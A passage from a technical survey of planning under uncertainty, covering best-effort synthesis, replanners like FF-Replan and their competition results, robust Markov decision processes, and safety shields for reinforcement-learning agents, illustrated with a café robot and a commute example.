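De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2023), in *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains*, extended the method to goals about the order of events, such as "collect the order before going to the table". They combine the planning problem with an automaton that tracks progress towards the goal, then solve two games on the result, one with the environment as an opponent and one with it as a partner.

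For such goals, the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete in the length of the goal formula, so the worst-case running time can grow as a double exponential, like $2^{2^n}$. It is EXPTIME-complete, a single exponential, in the size of the domain description. Ordinary synthesis, which looks only for winning strategies, has the same complexity in both respects. Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2021) had already found this equality for temporal logic goals more generally in *Best-Effort Synthesis*. For a plain reach goal with an explicit list of states, the two backward computations take only polynomial time in the number of states.

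So finding a best-effort strategy takes little extra computation, but the criterion often rules out too few strategies. Suppose the robot with the glass could also slide it down the banister, which works once in 100 attempts. In some environment the robot would stumble on the stairs, but the glass would slide down the banister unharmed. The stairs therefore don't dominate the banister, and both are best-effort strategies, although the stairs deliver 99 glasses in 100 and the banister delivers one. Neither strategy works in every environment where the other does, so we need probabilities to determine which is more likely to succeed.

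Retrying isn't automatically the better choice either. If the tray is missing, the robot can keep using its gripper or try to flick the glass onto the table. In some possible environment, the gripper slips every time but the flick succeeds. To rule out the flick, the designer has to add the fairness assumption and consider only environments in which the gripper eventually holds.

### Replanning after surprises

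FF-Replan (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) does almost no planning for what might go wrong. It turns an uncertain problem into a deterministic one, in which every action has a single known outcome. It passes this to FF, a fast planner for deterministic problems, and follows the plan that FF returns. If it reaches a state the plan didn't predict, it runs FF again from that state.

Yoon and colleagues tried two ways of removing the uncertainty. The single-outcome version uses the probabilities only to find each action's most likely outcome, then deletes the others. In the café, it deletes the slip and the stumble. The all-outcomes version turns each possible outcome into a separate action, so the planner can choose "grip and hold" or "grip and slip" as if it controlled which one happened. It plans as though Pistore and Vardi's friendly player picked every outcome.

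The all-outcomes version guarantees that it takes an action only if some sequence starting with that action could reach the goal, and that it stops when it enters a dead end. But it does not try to avoid dead ends. If the stairs took one step and the ramp took three, it would tend to choose the stairs whether the robot stumbled on 1 trip in 100 or on 99.

The lack of a guarantee matters much less if every mistake is reversible. If a glass slips, FF-Replan calls FF once more, while a slow planner that works out every contingency beforehand might not finish in time to act.

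### FF-Replan in the competitions

In the 2004 competition, each planner had 15 minutes per problem to run 30 trials. The organisers scored planners on how often they reached the goal and how many actions they used when they did. The single-outcome version of FF-Replan competed, and Yoon and colleagues later ran the all-outcomes version on the same 20 problems. The two versions' successes, added up by domain, were as follows.

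| Domain in 2004 | Problems | Dead ends | Single-outcome version (winner) | All-outcomes version (later) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 9 | No | 210 of 270 | 270 of 270 |
| Boxworld (deliveries) | 5 | No | 150 of 150 | 150 of 150 |
| Filing | 1 | No | 14 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Tyres, with paid rescue | 1 | No | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Air travel | 1 | No | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Exploding blocks | 1 | Yes | 3 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
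| Tyres, without rescue | 1 | Yes | 7 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Tower of Hanoi | 1 | Yes | 0 of 30 | 11 of 30 |

The winner reached the goal in 414 of 600 trials, and 360 of those successes came from Blocksworld and Boxworld. Both domains are ideal for deleting the unlikely outcomes, because the intended outcome of an action is always the most likely one, and an action that fails changes little.

In the air travel problem, each action needs a completing step that has a very small chance of working, so a planner has to repeat it many times. The single-outcome version kept only the failure, so it found no route to the goal. The all-outcomes version kept both the success and the failure, and it reached the goal every time.

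On the three problems with dead ends, the winner succeeded in only 10 of 90 trials, and four other planners did better. One of them got through the tyre problem without rescue in all 30 trials. That problem has two routes, only one of which has spare tyres. In the exploding blocks problem, putting a block down can set it off and destroy whatever lies beneath. A planner can let the blocks explode over something unimportant before building the tower. None of the other planners managed this even once, including those that reasoned explicitly about probabilities.

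Two years later the competition had 9 domains of 15 problems each, again with 30 trials per problem. Bonet and Givan (2006), in *Results of Probabilistic Track in the 5th International Planning Competition*, ranked four entrants. FPG, a planner by Buffet and Aberdeen, came first, succeeding in 54% of rounds, ahead of FOALP (34%), Paragraph (16%) and sfDP (7%). Bonet and Givan also charted the results of FF-Replan, which Givan co-authored, but left it out of the ranking. Its all-outcomes version would have won, with an average success rate of about 77%.

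| Domain in 2006 | Dead ends | FF-Replan, all outcomes | Best official entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | No | 86% | 100% (FOALP) |
| Elevators | No | 93% | 100% (FOALP) |
| Random | No | 100% | 65% (FPG) |
| Zenoworld (air travel) | No | 100% | 27% (FPG) |
| Exploding Blocksworld | Yes | 52% | 43% (FPG) |
| Drive | Yes | 71% | 56% (FPG) |
| Pitchcatch | Yes | 54% | 23% (FPG) |
| Schedule | Yes | 51% | 54% (FPG) |
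| Tireworld | Yes | 82% | 91% (Paragraph) |

FF-Replan averaged 95% on the four domains without dead ends and 62% on the five with them, while FPG averaged 58% and 50%. FF-Replan still led where mistakes could be permanent, but by 12 percentage points instead of 37.

Yoon and colleagues give two reasons why FF-Replan, which ignores dead ends, won domains that contain them. It could handle larger problems than its rivals, several of which scored zero in whole domains, and many of the dead ends were easy to avoid by luck. They investigated its surprising result in Tireworld and found that many instances needed no careful choice of route, and that in others FF-Replan had been lucky with its tyres. The new exploding blocks problems were also much easier than the 2004 one. Yoon and colleagues suggested that future organisers test their problems with a replanner and keep some on which it does badly.

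The single-outcome version of FF-Replan, which won in 2004, would not have won in 2006. It averages about 41% on the 2006 domains, behind FPG, and scores zero in Drive, Pitchcatch and Schedule. Even the all-outcomes version often took a roundabout route to the goal. In Blocksworld it used about 73 actions per successful trial, compared with 37 for FOALP, which solved every problem. Yoon and colleagues also tried having the planner look one step ahead. It simulated each available action several times, let FF-Replan finish each run, and took the action with the best results. This significantly improved performance on the 2006 exploding blocks problems.

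### Problems that punish carelessness

Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, used the term "probabilistically interesting" for problems that a replanner can't be expected to solve well. *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018), a blog post that summarises their criteria, lists three conditions: the problem has more than one path to the goal, the agent has some choice about which path it follows, and at some point it can choose between two actions that both keep the goal possible but carry different risks of a dead end.

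Blocksworld fails the third condition because a dropped block can always be picked up again. A problem can also fail it when dead ends are everywhere but the agent can do nothing to make them less likely. Careful planning therefore doesn't always help, even when success can't be guaranteed. For example, the robot that must carry out 20 risky steps in a fixed order has no guaranteed plan, but a replanner would do as well as the most careful planner because the robot has no choices to make.

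In Little and Thiebaux's smallest interesting problem, a person is stuck on a roof after their ladder has fallen. If they call for help, someone will certainly put the ladder back. If they climb down alone, they have a 40% chance of falling and breaking their neck. A planner that considers only the most likely outcome of each action chooses the climb, because it treats the climb as safe and that plan is shorter. A planner that looks for the shortest plan and assumes it can pick any possible outcome makes the same choice. With either planner, the climber falls 40% of the time, although they could have got down safely in two steps by calling for help and then using the ladder.

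One refinement does solve this problem by giving each outcome a cost of $-\log p$, where $p$ is its probability, so that the lowest-cost path is the most likely one. Climbing alone costs about 0.51 and calling for help costs 0. But the most likely path needn't belong to the best policy. Suppose one action works half the time and otherwise leaves the agent where it was, while a second works 60% of the time and otherwise kills the agent. A planner using these costs chooses the second action, because its path costs 0.51 rather than 0.69, even though an agent that keeps trying the first will succeed with probability 1.

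Little and Thiebaux also introduced triangle tireworld, which extends the same trap to larger problems. In this road network, which Steinmetz and colleagues also used, each move has a 50% chance of giving the car a flat tyre. The short route passes through places without spares, where a flat tyre strands the car for good, while the safe route is longer. If the short route has $k$ places without spares, the car gets through them all with probability $0.5^k$, which is 1 in 8 for three places and less than 1 in 1,000 for ten. Replanning doesn't help a planner that takes the short route, because once the car has a flat tyre at a place without a spare, no plan can reach the goal.

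### Later planners

Replanners kept winning for a while. RFF, by Teichteil-Königsbuch, Kuter and Infantes, won the 2008 competition by preparing for some surprises. It starts with a plan for a deterministic version of the problem, finds other states that following the plan might lead to, and adds plans for those until the probability of reaching a state without a plan falls below a threshold. This limits the chance of having to replan, but not the chance of a dead end, because a state with a plan may still lead to one. Schmalz's *Probabilistic Replanning with Guarantees* describes the best current replanners as finding a solution quickly and improving it if they have time, without guaranteeing that it is optimal or certain to reach the goal.

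By 2011 the organisers were scoring planners on the reward they collected over a fixed number of steps. Keller and Eyerich's PROST won that year. It builds on UCT, which simulates many runs from the current state using the real probabilities, focuses on the actions that have gone well so far, and then takes the one that looks best. A simulated run can reach a dead end, so UCT may detect the danger before it acts.

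*Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning* (Chan, Roberts and Nau, 2025) tested whether subgoals could make UCT more efficient. A landmark is a condition that every successful run must satisfy at some point, such as "the robot has the glass". The paper's planner, LAMP, weighs each action's value for reaching the next landmark against its value for reaching the final goal. A weight of 0 gives ordinary UCT, and a weight of 1 makes LAMP pursue only the landmark. A run scores 1 for reaching the goal plus $e^{-c/10}$ for taking $c$ actions, so any successful run scores higher than any failed one.

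LAMP finds its landmarks in an all-outcomes version of the problem, the same simplification that FF-Replan uses. Any run that reaches the goal, even a lucky one, has to pass through these landmarks, but they contain no information about which way of reaching them is safe.

This rarely mattered on problems without dead ends, where LAMP significantly outperformed UCT in 25 of 29. In one elevator problem with ten simulated runs per decision, LAMP needed an average of 23 actions and UCT 176. With dead ends, LAMP was significantly better in only 11 of 29 problems. Chan and colleagues selected one problem from each of three domains to show how much the effect varies, and measured the share of 75 attempts that reached the goal.

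| Domain | Weight on landmark | 5 simulated runs | 20 runs | 100 runs | 500 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploding Blocksworld | 0 (UCT) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| | 1 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Tireworld | 0 (UCT) | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| | 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| | 1 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Triangle tireworld | 0 (UCT) | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
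| | 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| | 1 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

In triangle tireworld, the quickest way to the first landmark leads onto the unsafe part of the network. When the planner put all its weight on the landmark, it fell from 35% to 8% as it did more simulation, because it got better at reaching the landmark quickly and so left the safe route. Chan and colleagues picked this problem as a worst case for their method, so the result is weak evidence of how LAMP would do on an average road network.

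Exploding Blocksworld also has dead ends, but giving landmarks moderate weight helped there. Without landmarks, UCT almost never reached the goal when it could simulate only a few runs. Caution doesn't help a planner that never finds a way to the goal, and FF-Replan beat its slower rivals in 2006 for the same reason.

### Why the choice of problems decides the winner

The two tyre problems of 2004 are close to a controlled comparison, because they are similar except that in one the driver can pay to have a spare brought out. FF-Replan succeeded in 30 of 30 trials with this service and in 7 of 30 without it, though it disregarded risk equally in both. Organisers could therefore have made FF-Replan look good or bad by including one version more often than the other.

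On the 2006 domains without dead ends, FF-Replan led FPG by 37 points. Suppose an organiser mixed such domains with problems like triangle tireworld, on which a careful planner always succeeded and a replanner succeeded one time in ten. The replanner would trail by 90 points on each of these problems, so by a rough calculation it would stay ahead overall until they made up about 29% of the competition. In 2004, only 3 of the 20 problems had dead ends.

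The figure depends on the careful planner being fast enough to finish, and it includes only dead ends that a better choice would have avoided. More than half of the 2006 domains had dead ends, but many problems in those domains required little care, so the replanner still won.

The scoring also favoured risk. A stranded car and a car that never left the garage each counted as one failed trial, so trying could not lower a planner's score. A planner that acted only when it had a strong plan would have scored zero even in Blocksworld, where a block can slip on every attempt. If the organisers had subtracted points for each stranded car, a planner that left the car in the garage could have beaten one that usually stranded it.

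Triangle tireworld rewards caution, but it can't distinguish the worst-case standard from the probabilistic one. Its safe route reaches the goal with probability 1, so a planner that requires certainty and a planner that maximises its chance of success will both take it. When even the safest route carries some risk, the planner that requires certainty stays where it is, while the other still drives.

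## What a worst-case objective gives up when it can be met

Every plan that is guaranteed to deliver the café's glass earns less than taking the stairs. The reason is easier to see in an example where nothing can break and only time matters. *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) describes an employee who can get to work by car, train or bicycle.

### Three ways to get to work

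In *Reconciling Rationality and Stochasticity* (Randour, 2016), an employee can get to work by bicycle, car or train. The bicycle always takes 45 minutes. The car takes 21, 31 or 71 minutes in light, medium or heavy traffic, with probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The train takes 37 minutes if it is on time, which happens 9 mornings in 10. If it is late, the employee can wait 3 minutes, after which the train comes with probability 0.9, or go home and take the car or the bicycle.

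If every further wait has the same odds, the three choices compare as follows.

| Choice | Average (minutes) | Worst case (minutes) | Arrives within 40 minutes | Arrives within 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 33 | 71 | 90% | 90% |
| Train, however long the wait | 37.3 | No limit | 99% | All but 1 morning in 100 million |
| Bicycle | 45 | 45 | Never | Always |

An employee who wants the lowest average travel time takes the car. One who wants to arrive within 40 minutes on at least 95% of mornings has to take the train. One who has an important meeting in an hour and wants a guarantee of arriving on time takes the bicycle.

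The bicycle also has the best worst case, but on average it takes 12 minutes a day longer than the car, or 44 hours over 220 working days. The cyclist arrives 26 minutes before the driver on the one day in ten with heavy traffic, and 14 or 24 minutes after the driver on other days.

The train fails the worst-case standard only because it could be late eight times in a row, which would make it miss the 60-minute limit. Randour points out that raising the limit wouldn't help, because however high the limit, a long enough run of delays would exceed it.

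The calculation behind the worst-case choice resembles the backward computation for strong plans, but it also counts minutes. Let $C(s,i)$ be the shortest travel time that the employee can guarantee from place $s$ using at most $i$ actions. It starts at 0 for work and at infinity for everywhere else. Each round then computes

$$C(s,i)=\min\Big[\,C(s,i-1),\ \min_a \max_{s'}\big(w(a)+C(s',i-1)\big)\Big]$$

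where $w(a)$ is the duration of action $a$ and $s'$ ranges over the places or situations it can lead to. The inner maximum picks the worst outcome, so the car counts as 71 minutes. The calculation needs at most as many rounds as there are states, because a plan with a guaranteed arrival time never loops. A planner that wants the lowest average instead weights the outcomes by their probabilities, so the car counts as 33. It can't rely on the same limit on rounds, because a policy with a good average may loop, as waiting for a late train does. Randour and colleagues use linear programming for this version, and it too takes only polynomial time.

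### Guaranteeing a limit and optimising within it

The employee with the meeting needs to arrive within 60 minutes, and the bicycle arrives in 45. A planner that only minimises the worst case makes no use of the remaining 15 minutes. *Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees* (Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues, 2013) proposes a way to use them, called beyond-worst-case synthesis. The designer sets a limit that every run must respect, and the planner finds the policy with the best average among those that respect it.

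For the commute, the answer is to go to the station and wait for the train, but to go home and cycle if it is late three times in a row. This takes at most 58 minutes, which is within the limit. It averages about 37 minutes, recovering about 8 of the 12 minutes lost by cycling.

Randour and colleagues describe how to compute such a plan. The planner first adds the elapsed time to each state, so "in the waiting room after 5 minutes" and "in the waiting room after 8 minutes" become separate states. States past the 60-minute limit have no permitted actions. The planner then deletes every action that could lead to a state with no permitted actions, except states where the employee has arrived on time, and repeats this until nothing is left to delete. Finally, it ignores the worst case and minimises the average using only the remaining actions.

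The first stage removes the car, because getting to work by car takes 71 minutes in heavy traffic. It keeps the train because the employee can still turn back. It allows waiting in the station at first, but not after the third delay. Going home at that point already makes the whole trip 58 minutes, so waiting another 3 minutes would make it 61.

The plan needs memory because the employee has to count the delays. Minimizing only the average or only the worst case doesn't require memory, since each goal has an optimal policy that depends only on the current place. Combining the two goals also makes the computation harder. The problem is NP-hard, and the known algorithm's running time grows with the limit itself rather than with the number of digits needed to write it. Measuring the hour in seconds instead of minutes would give the planner about 60 times as many states to consider.

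The combination doesn't always make the problem harder in this sense. Bruyère and colleagues also study systems that run forever, where the aim is a good long-run average per step. For these systems, deciding whether a suitable finite-memory policy exists is in the same complexity class (NP ∩ coNP) as the worst-case problem alone.

The café robot can likewise try the gripper twice and, if the glass slips both times, use the tray and the ramp. This takes at most four actions and earns 3.68 points on average. The strong plan earns 2, and gripping without a limit on attempts earns 3.75, so a plan with a strict limit recovers nearly all the difference.

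But the robot can't use it to take the stairs. A late train or a slipped glass delays the agent, which can still switch to the safe option afterwards. If the robot stumbles on the stairs, the glass breaks, and switching to the ramp can't undo that. If the guarantee is that no glass ever breaks, the planner removes the stairs at the first stage.

How much the average improves therefore depends on the limit. If the employee must arrive within 45 minutes, only the bicycle meets the limit. A limit of 60 minutes also allows the train with a way back, and a limit of 71 allows the car. For an employee who has an hour, minimizing the worst case would still mean choosing the bicycle, which is slower on average than the train with a way back.

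### Ten steps or perhaps one

Jensen and Veloso compared a similar choice, between a chain of $n$ steps and a risky short cut, in two example domains. In Domain 1, the short cut may loop forever. Their strong-cyclic algorithm returns a strong plan whenever one exists, so it returns the chain.

Jensen and Veloso give a best-case and worst-case length of $n$ for the chain, and a best case of 1 and a worst case of infinity for the short cut. They observe that the best case may be much more probable than the infinite one. Neither figure is the short cut's expected length, which depends on how often it works. If it works with probability $q$ on each attempt, and failure leaves the agent at the start, it takes $1/q$ steps on average. Compared with a chain of 10 steps, a short cut that works half the time takes 2 steps on average, while one that works once in 20 attempts takes 20. A planner that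 went by the best case would choose the short cut either way, since its best case is always one step.

An agent that can count its attempts can have both a bounded worst case and a low average. If the shortcut works half the time, the agent can try it up to three times and then take the chain. This plan takes 3 steps on average and 13 at worst, while the chain alone always takes 10.

In Domain 2, where the short cut may lead to a dead end, the algorithm again returns the chain, although its steps may fail too. Suppose the chain has 10 steps, each of which works half the time and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. The chain then takes 20 steps on average. If the short cut works 99 times in 100, it is worth taking as long as getting stuck is no worse than about 1,900 extra steps. Getting stuck might be within that limit for a program that has to be restarted, but probably not for a robot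 that falls into a river.

Randour also gives the example of a robotic lawnmower. In sunny weather it can mow slowly, which takes 10 units of time and always works, or fast, which takes 2 but may wake a cat. If the cat attacks, the mower returns to its base without having cut the grass and loses 40 units of time to repairs. Randour's controller never mows fast, because the cat might attack every time.

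### When the probabilities are uncertain

The train's good record in the table assumes that the delays are independent. On the day of a strike, the train never comes, and an employee who keeps waiting for it never gets to work. One who goes home after three delays still arrives within 58 minutes, and that guarantee doesn't depend on the probabilities.

On a strike day, the plan takes 13 minutes longer than cycling straight away. By a rough calculation, it is still faster on average than cycling unless there is a strike on more than about 37 mornings in 100.

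Randour and colleagues treat strikes more directly in a second version of the commute. There may be a train strike, an accident on the highway, both or neither, and the employee leaves home without knowing which. They ask for a single policy that arrives on time with probability 0.95 in each of the four cases. The time limit is 40 minutes without a strike, 50 with a strike but no accident, and 75 with both.

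Under the policy, the employee goes to the station and waits at most twice, then runs home and drives. If the car fails to make progress twice on the highway, the employee switches to a slower road. The requirement is worst-case about which of the four situations holds but probabilistic about what happens within it, and it doesn't depend on an estimate of how often strikes occur.

Robust Markov decision processes, or robust MDPs, extend this from a short list of models to a whole range. The designer specifies an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$, which contains every set of transition probabilities considered plausible. If $R(\pi,P)$ is the average return of policy $\pi$ when the true probabilities are $P$, the aim is to find

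$$\max_\pi \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}} R(\pi,P)$$

In the simplest case, each state $s$ and action $a$ has its own set $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ of plausible probabilities for the next state. The best guaranteed value of each state then satisfies

$$v(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\lambda\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,v(s')\Big]$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is a discount factor that reduces the weight of later rewards. This is the usual equation for an MDP with a minimum added. The planner assumes that each action has the most damaging probabilities in its set, then chooses the action that does best on that assumption.

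A robust policy can still fail on individual runs. It maximises the average return under the worst plausible model, so it may take the stairs and occasionally break a glass. Planning for the worst model is the same as planning for the worst outcome only if the uncertainty set allows every possible probability for each listed outcome. The worst model in the set then makes the worst outcome certain, and the planner again faces Pistore and Vardi's hostile player.

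### How the uncertainty set adds pessimism

Suppose the café deducts 100 points for a broken glass, and the robot's estimated chance of stumbling on the stairs is 1%. Gripping the glass and taking the stairs earns 6.65 points on average, while taking the ramp earns 3.75. The stairs earn more on average until the chance of stumbling reaches about 3.6%.

If the uncertainty set runs up to 3%, the robust policy is to take the stairs. If it runs up to 4%, the robust policy is to take the ramp, and the café loses 2.9 points per delivery if the original estimate was right. So widening the interval can change the policy even if the estimate stays the same.

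More data narrows the interval. If the robot has stumbled once in 100 trips, a standard 95% confidence interval for its chance of stumbling runs up to about 5.4%, and the robust policy takes the ramp. If it has stumbled 100 times in 10,000 trips, the interval runs up to about 1.2%, and the robust policy takes the stairs. Part of the performance lost to caution is therefore due to having too little data on the risk.

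A second source of pessimism is the assumption, called rectangularity, that the probabilities can take their worst values in every state at once. Under (s,a)-rectangularity, the probabilities for each state and action vary independently of all the others, as in the equation above. Under s-rectangularity, the probabilities for different actions in one state may be related, but those for different states remain independent.

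Suppose the café's staircase has two flights and the café owns one rubber mat. The robot stumbles on 1% of trips down the flight with the mat and 4% of trips down the other, but it doesn't know which flight has the mat. Its chance of breaking the glass on the stairs is about 5% wherever the mat is. A rectangular set includes the case where neither flight has the mat, which raises the worst-case chance to 7.8%. If breaking a glass loses the robot 50 points, it should take the stairs whenever the risk is below about 6.7%. With the rectangular set, the robot therefore takes the ramp, even though the stairs are better wherever the mat is.

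Rectangular sets are popular because planners can solve them efficiently, while the problem is NP-hard for general sets. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, propose a compromise. They write the probabilities for each state and action as a weighted mixture of a few underlying factors:

$$P_{s,a}=\sum_{i=1}^{r}u^i_{s,a}\,w_i$$

The weights $u^i_{s,a}$ are fixed and only the factors $w_i$ are uncertain. In a hospital, for example, a factor might reflect genetics or the course of a particular disease, which affect a patient in every state of health. The factors can still vary independently of each other, but a change in one affects every state that uses it. Goyal and Grand-Clement show that a planner can find the best policy for such a set efficiently. They also show that this policy need not choose actions at random, whereas the best policy for an s-rectangular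 set sometimes must.

### What robustness cost in two small models

Goyal and Grand-Clement tested both kinds of set on two small problems. In the first, a machine's wear is modeled with eight states, and its owner decides when to repair it. In the second, a doctor chooses a low, medium or high drug dose for a patient, whose health is modeled with five living states and one for death. Higher doses are more invasive and earn less reward per period, but they affect how the patient's health changes.

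The results are scaled so that the policy that is best for the estimated probabilities, ignoring their uncertainty, scores 100 if the estimates are right. In the results below, each factor (for the factor set) or each probability (for the s-rectangular set) can be wrong by up to 0.09.

| Problem | Policy | Score if the estimates are right | Worst score, factor set | Worst score, s-rectangular set |
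|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Ignores uncertainty | 100 | 90.04 | 85.46 |
| Machine | Robust for the factor set (same policy) | 100 | 90.04 | 85.46 |
| Machine | Robust for the s-rectangular set | 97.81 | Not given | 86.62 |
| Patient | Ignores uncertainty | 100 | 35.63 | 31.51 |
| Patient | Robust for the factor set | 92.92 | 36.56 | Not given |
| Patient | Robust for the s-rectangular set | 89.56 | Not given | 38.69 |

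In the machine problem, the policy for the s-rectangular set loses 2.19 points under the estimates and gains 1.16 in its worst case. In the patient problem, it loses 10.44 and gains 7.18. The policy for the factor set loses 7.08 in the patient problem and gains only 0.93, which is worthwhile only if the worst case is quite likely. With a smaller error of 0.05, the factor-set policy loses nothing in either problem because it scores the same as the policy that ignores uncertainty.

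The two sets have different shapes and neither contains the other, so the gap between the last two columns reflects more than rectangularity. Goyal and Grand-Clement made a fairer comparison by randomly drawing 10,000 sets of probabilities around the estimates and running both robust policies on all of them.

In the machine problem, with independent errors of up to 0.09, the policy that ignores uncertainty averaged 97.55 and the policy for the s-rectangular set averaged 95.79. In the patient problem, with errors of up to 0.05, the policy for the factor set averaged 82.08 and the s-rectangular policy averaged 74.52. The s-rectangular policy therefore did worse both when the estimates were right and when they were wrong at random, and did better only against errors chosen to do the most damage.

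In these two toy problems, robustness reduces the return by anywhere from zero to about a tenth, but two examples aren't enough to establish the typical loss.

### No limit to the damage from a wrong model

The patient problem also shows why someone might want a robust policy. The policy that ignores uncertainty scores 100 under the estimates but can fall to about a third of that when the errors are at their worst. An error of 0.05 or 0.09 can have a large effect because it can apply in every period. Suppose a patient would otherwise live indefinitely. With the discount factor of 0.95 used here, that patient's lifetime rewards are worth 20 periods' reward. An extra 5% chance of death in each period reduces this to 10.3 periods, or 51% of the original value, and an extra 9% reduces it to 7.4 periods, or 37%. These percentages are close to the worst scores of 50.26 and 35.63 that Goyal and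 Grand-Clement report for the factor set.

A non-robust policy can do arbitrarily badly even when the probabilities change very little. To prove this, suppose a machine has a fast setting that earns 1 point per period and a gentle setting that earns 0.99. According to the estimates, neither setting ever breaks the machine, so a planner that trusts the estimates chooses the fast one. In fact, the fast setting permanently breaks the machine with some small probability $\varepsilon$ in each period.

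The gentle setting is worth $0.99/(1-\lambda)$ in total, while the fast one is worth

$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda(1-\varepsilon)}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 and $\lambda$ is 0.9999, the gentle setting is worth 9,900 points and the fast one about 909. If $\lambda$ is 0.999999, the values are 990,000 and about 999. As $\lambda$ approaches 1, the ratio of the fast setting's return to the gentle setting's approaches zero, however small $\varepsilon$ is. A robust policy whose uncertainty set included the breakdown would give up 1% of the return to avoid this loss.

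So neither approach is always better. Goyal and Grand-Clement's machine loses at most about 15% when the model is wrong, and the robust policy recovers only about 1 point of that. The machine with two settings can lose almost everything, and protecting it gives up 1% of performance. A designer has to estimate both the loss from a wrong model and the performance given up to prevent it. That loss tends to be larger where a failure is permanent and the agent runs for a long time, because a small error then has many chances to do lasting harm.

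### Moving patients to intensive care

*Robust Policies for Proactive ICU Transfers* (Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues, 2020) studies robust policies for choosing which ward patients to move to the intensive care unit (ICU) before they deteriorate. Unplanned transfers tend to have worse results, but the ICU has few beds. Every six hours, an alert system estimates each ward patient's chance of deteriorating badly in the next 12 hours. The study used 174,632 hospital stays from a set of 296,381 at 21 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in Northern California.

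The researchers sorted patients into ten levels of severity and proved that, under their assumptions, the best robust policy and the best policy that trusts the estimates each transfer everyone above a severity threshold. They also proved that the robust policy's threshold is never higher than the other's, so it transfers at least as many patients.

Caution here means transferring more patients, because the model gives an early transfer a fixed value, while a patient's progress on the ward depends on estimated probabilities. Pessimism about those probabilities makes staying on the ward look worse but leaves the value of a transfer unchanged. If the uncertainty had been about what happens in intensive care, the robust policy might well have transferred fewer patients.

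The extra transfers use beds that other patients may need. Grand-Clément and colleagues cite an earlier simulation study in which Hu and others warned that overly aggressive transfers can fill the ICU, and a full ICU is associated with worse outcomes. In their own simulations, small changes in the probabilities were enough to worsen mortality, length of stay and ICU occupancy under the policy computed as if the estimates were exact. Because they had so much data, the margins behind their 95% confidence intervals were only about 0.0001 to 0.001, compared with 0.05 to 0.09 in the toy problems.

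They also found that treating the uncertainty at each level of severity as independent can be overly conservative, which agrees with the results on the toy problems. Their simulations suggest that transferring only the riskiest patients could reduce deaths and shorten stays without filling many more beds, even in the worst case. No hospital tried these policies on patients. The model also simplifies the decision, because in practice an alert leads to a series of clinical judgements that may not end in a transfer.

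### Recovering performance without weakening the guarantee

Several policies can share the best worst-case return and still perform very differently under other plausible models. An ordinary robust planner does not distinguish between them. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate et al., 2025) adds a second requirement, based on best-effort strategies in games. An optimal robust best-effort policy must achieve the best worst-case return, and no other policy that does so may dominate it across the uncertainty set. The paper proves that such a policy always exists and gives an algorithm that finds one with little more computation than ordinary robust planning.

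Suppose the café installs a lift beside the ramp. The ramp always carries a 5-point penalty. The lift's penalty is 1 point if it runs smoothly and 5 if it jams, and the café knows only that it jams on between 10% and 100% of trips. In the worst case, the lift jams every time and its penalty equals the ramp's, so a robust planner may choose either. The best-effort requirement selects the lift, because its average penalty is the same as the ramp's under the worst model and lower under all the others. If the lift jams on 10% of trips, choosing it lowers the penalty by 3.6 points per delivery on average, without weakening the guarantee.

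Now suppose a jam costs 5.01 points instead of 5. The lift's worst-case cost rises to 5.01, so only the ramp has the best worst case. The planner has to take the ramp and lose the 3.6 points to avoid an extra worst-case cost of 0.01 points. The best-effort requirement can't prevent this, because it only breaks ties between policies with the same worst case.

Ties can be common when the worst case is hopeless. If the ramp is closed and the uncertainty set allows the robot to stumble on every trip, all policies tie with a worst-case goal probability of zero, including leaving the glass on the counter. Under the best-effort requirement, the robot then takes the stairs, since they succeed under every model in which it doesn't always stumble. But if the café charges a penalty for broken glass, leaving the glass on the counter has a strictly better worst case, so there is no tie to break and the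 robot leaves it there.

To recover more than this, the designer has to accept a slightly lower worst-case return. For the café's lift, a tolerance of 0.01 points would be enough.

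## Why safety filters block useful actions

The methods described so far compute a policy from scratch. But developers often already have an agent, trained by reinforcement learning, whose policy is hard to check or change. They can add a shield, which checks each action the agent proposes and replaces those it classifies as unsafe. A shield requires a model of the risks but doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its actions, so the same shield works with any agent.

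### A shield for a zero-risk rule

To build a classical shield, the designer lists the bad states and runs the computation described earlier for avoidance goals. The resulting safe set contains every state from which the agent can avoid harm forever, whatever happens.

While the agent runs, the shield checks whether every possible outcome of each proposed action stays inside the safe set. If so, the action goes ahead; otherwise, the shield substitutes an action that passes the check.

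Suppose the café's ramp is open, but the robot selects the stairs while carrying the glass. The glass could break, so the shield sends the robot down the ramp instead. Unlike the cruder shield in the first example, this one still lets the robot carry napkins down the stairs.

The shield also has to block some actions that do no immediate harm. Suppose a one-way door leads to a conveyor belt that drops the robot onto the stairs. Going through the door can't itself break the glass, but afterwards the robot has no way to avoid the risk of breaking it. The belt is outside the safe set, so the shield stops the robot from going through the door.

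To enforce a zero-risk rule, a shield must block every action that can lead outside the safe set, but it need not block any others. Every policy that takes such an action has some chance of causing harm, so a policy that meets the rule never proposes one. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Macák and colleagues (2026) call a shield that blocks only these actions maximally permissive, because it never interferes with an agent that already obeys the rule.

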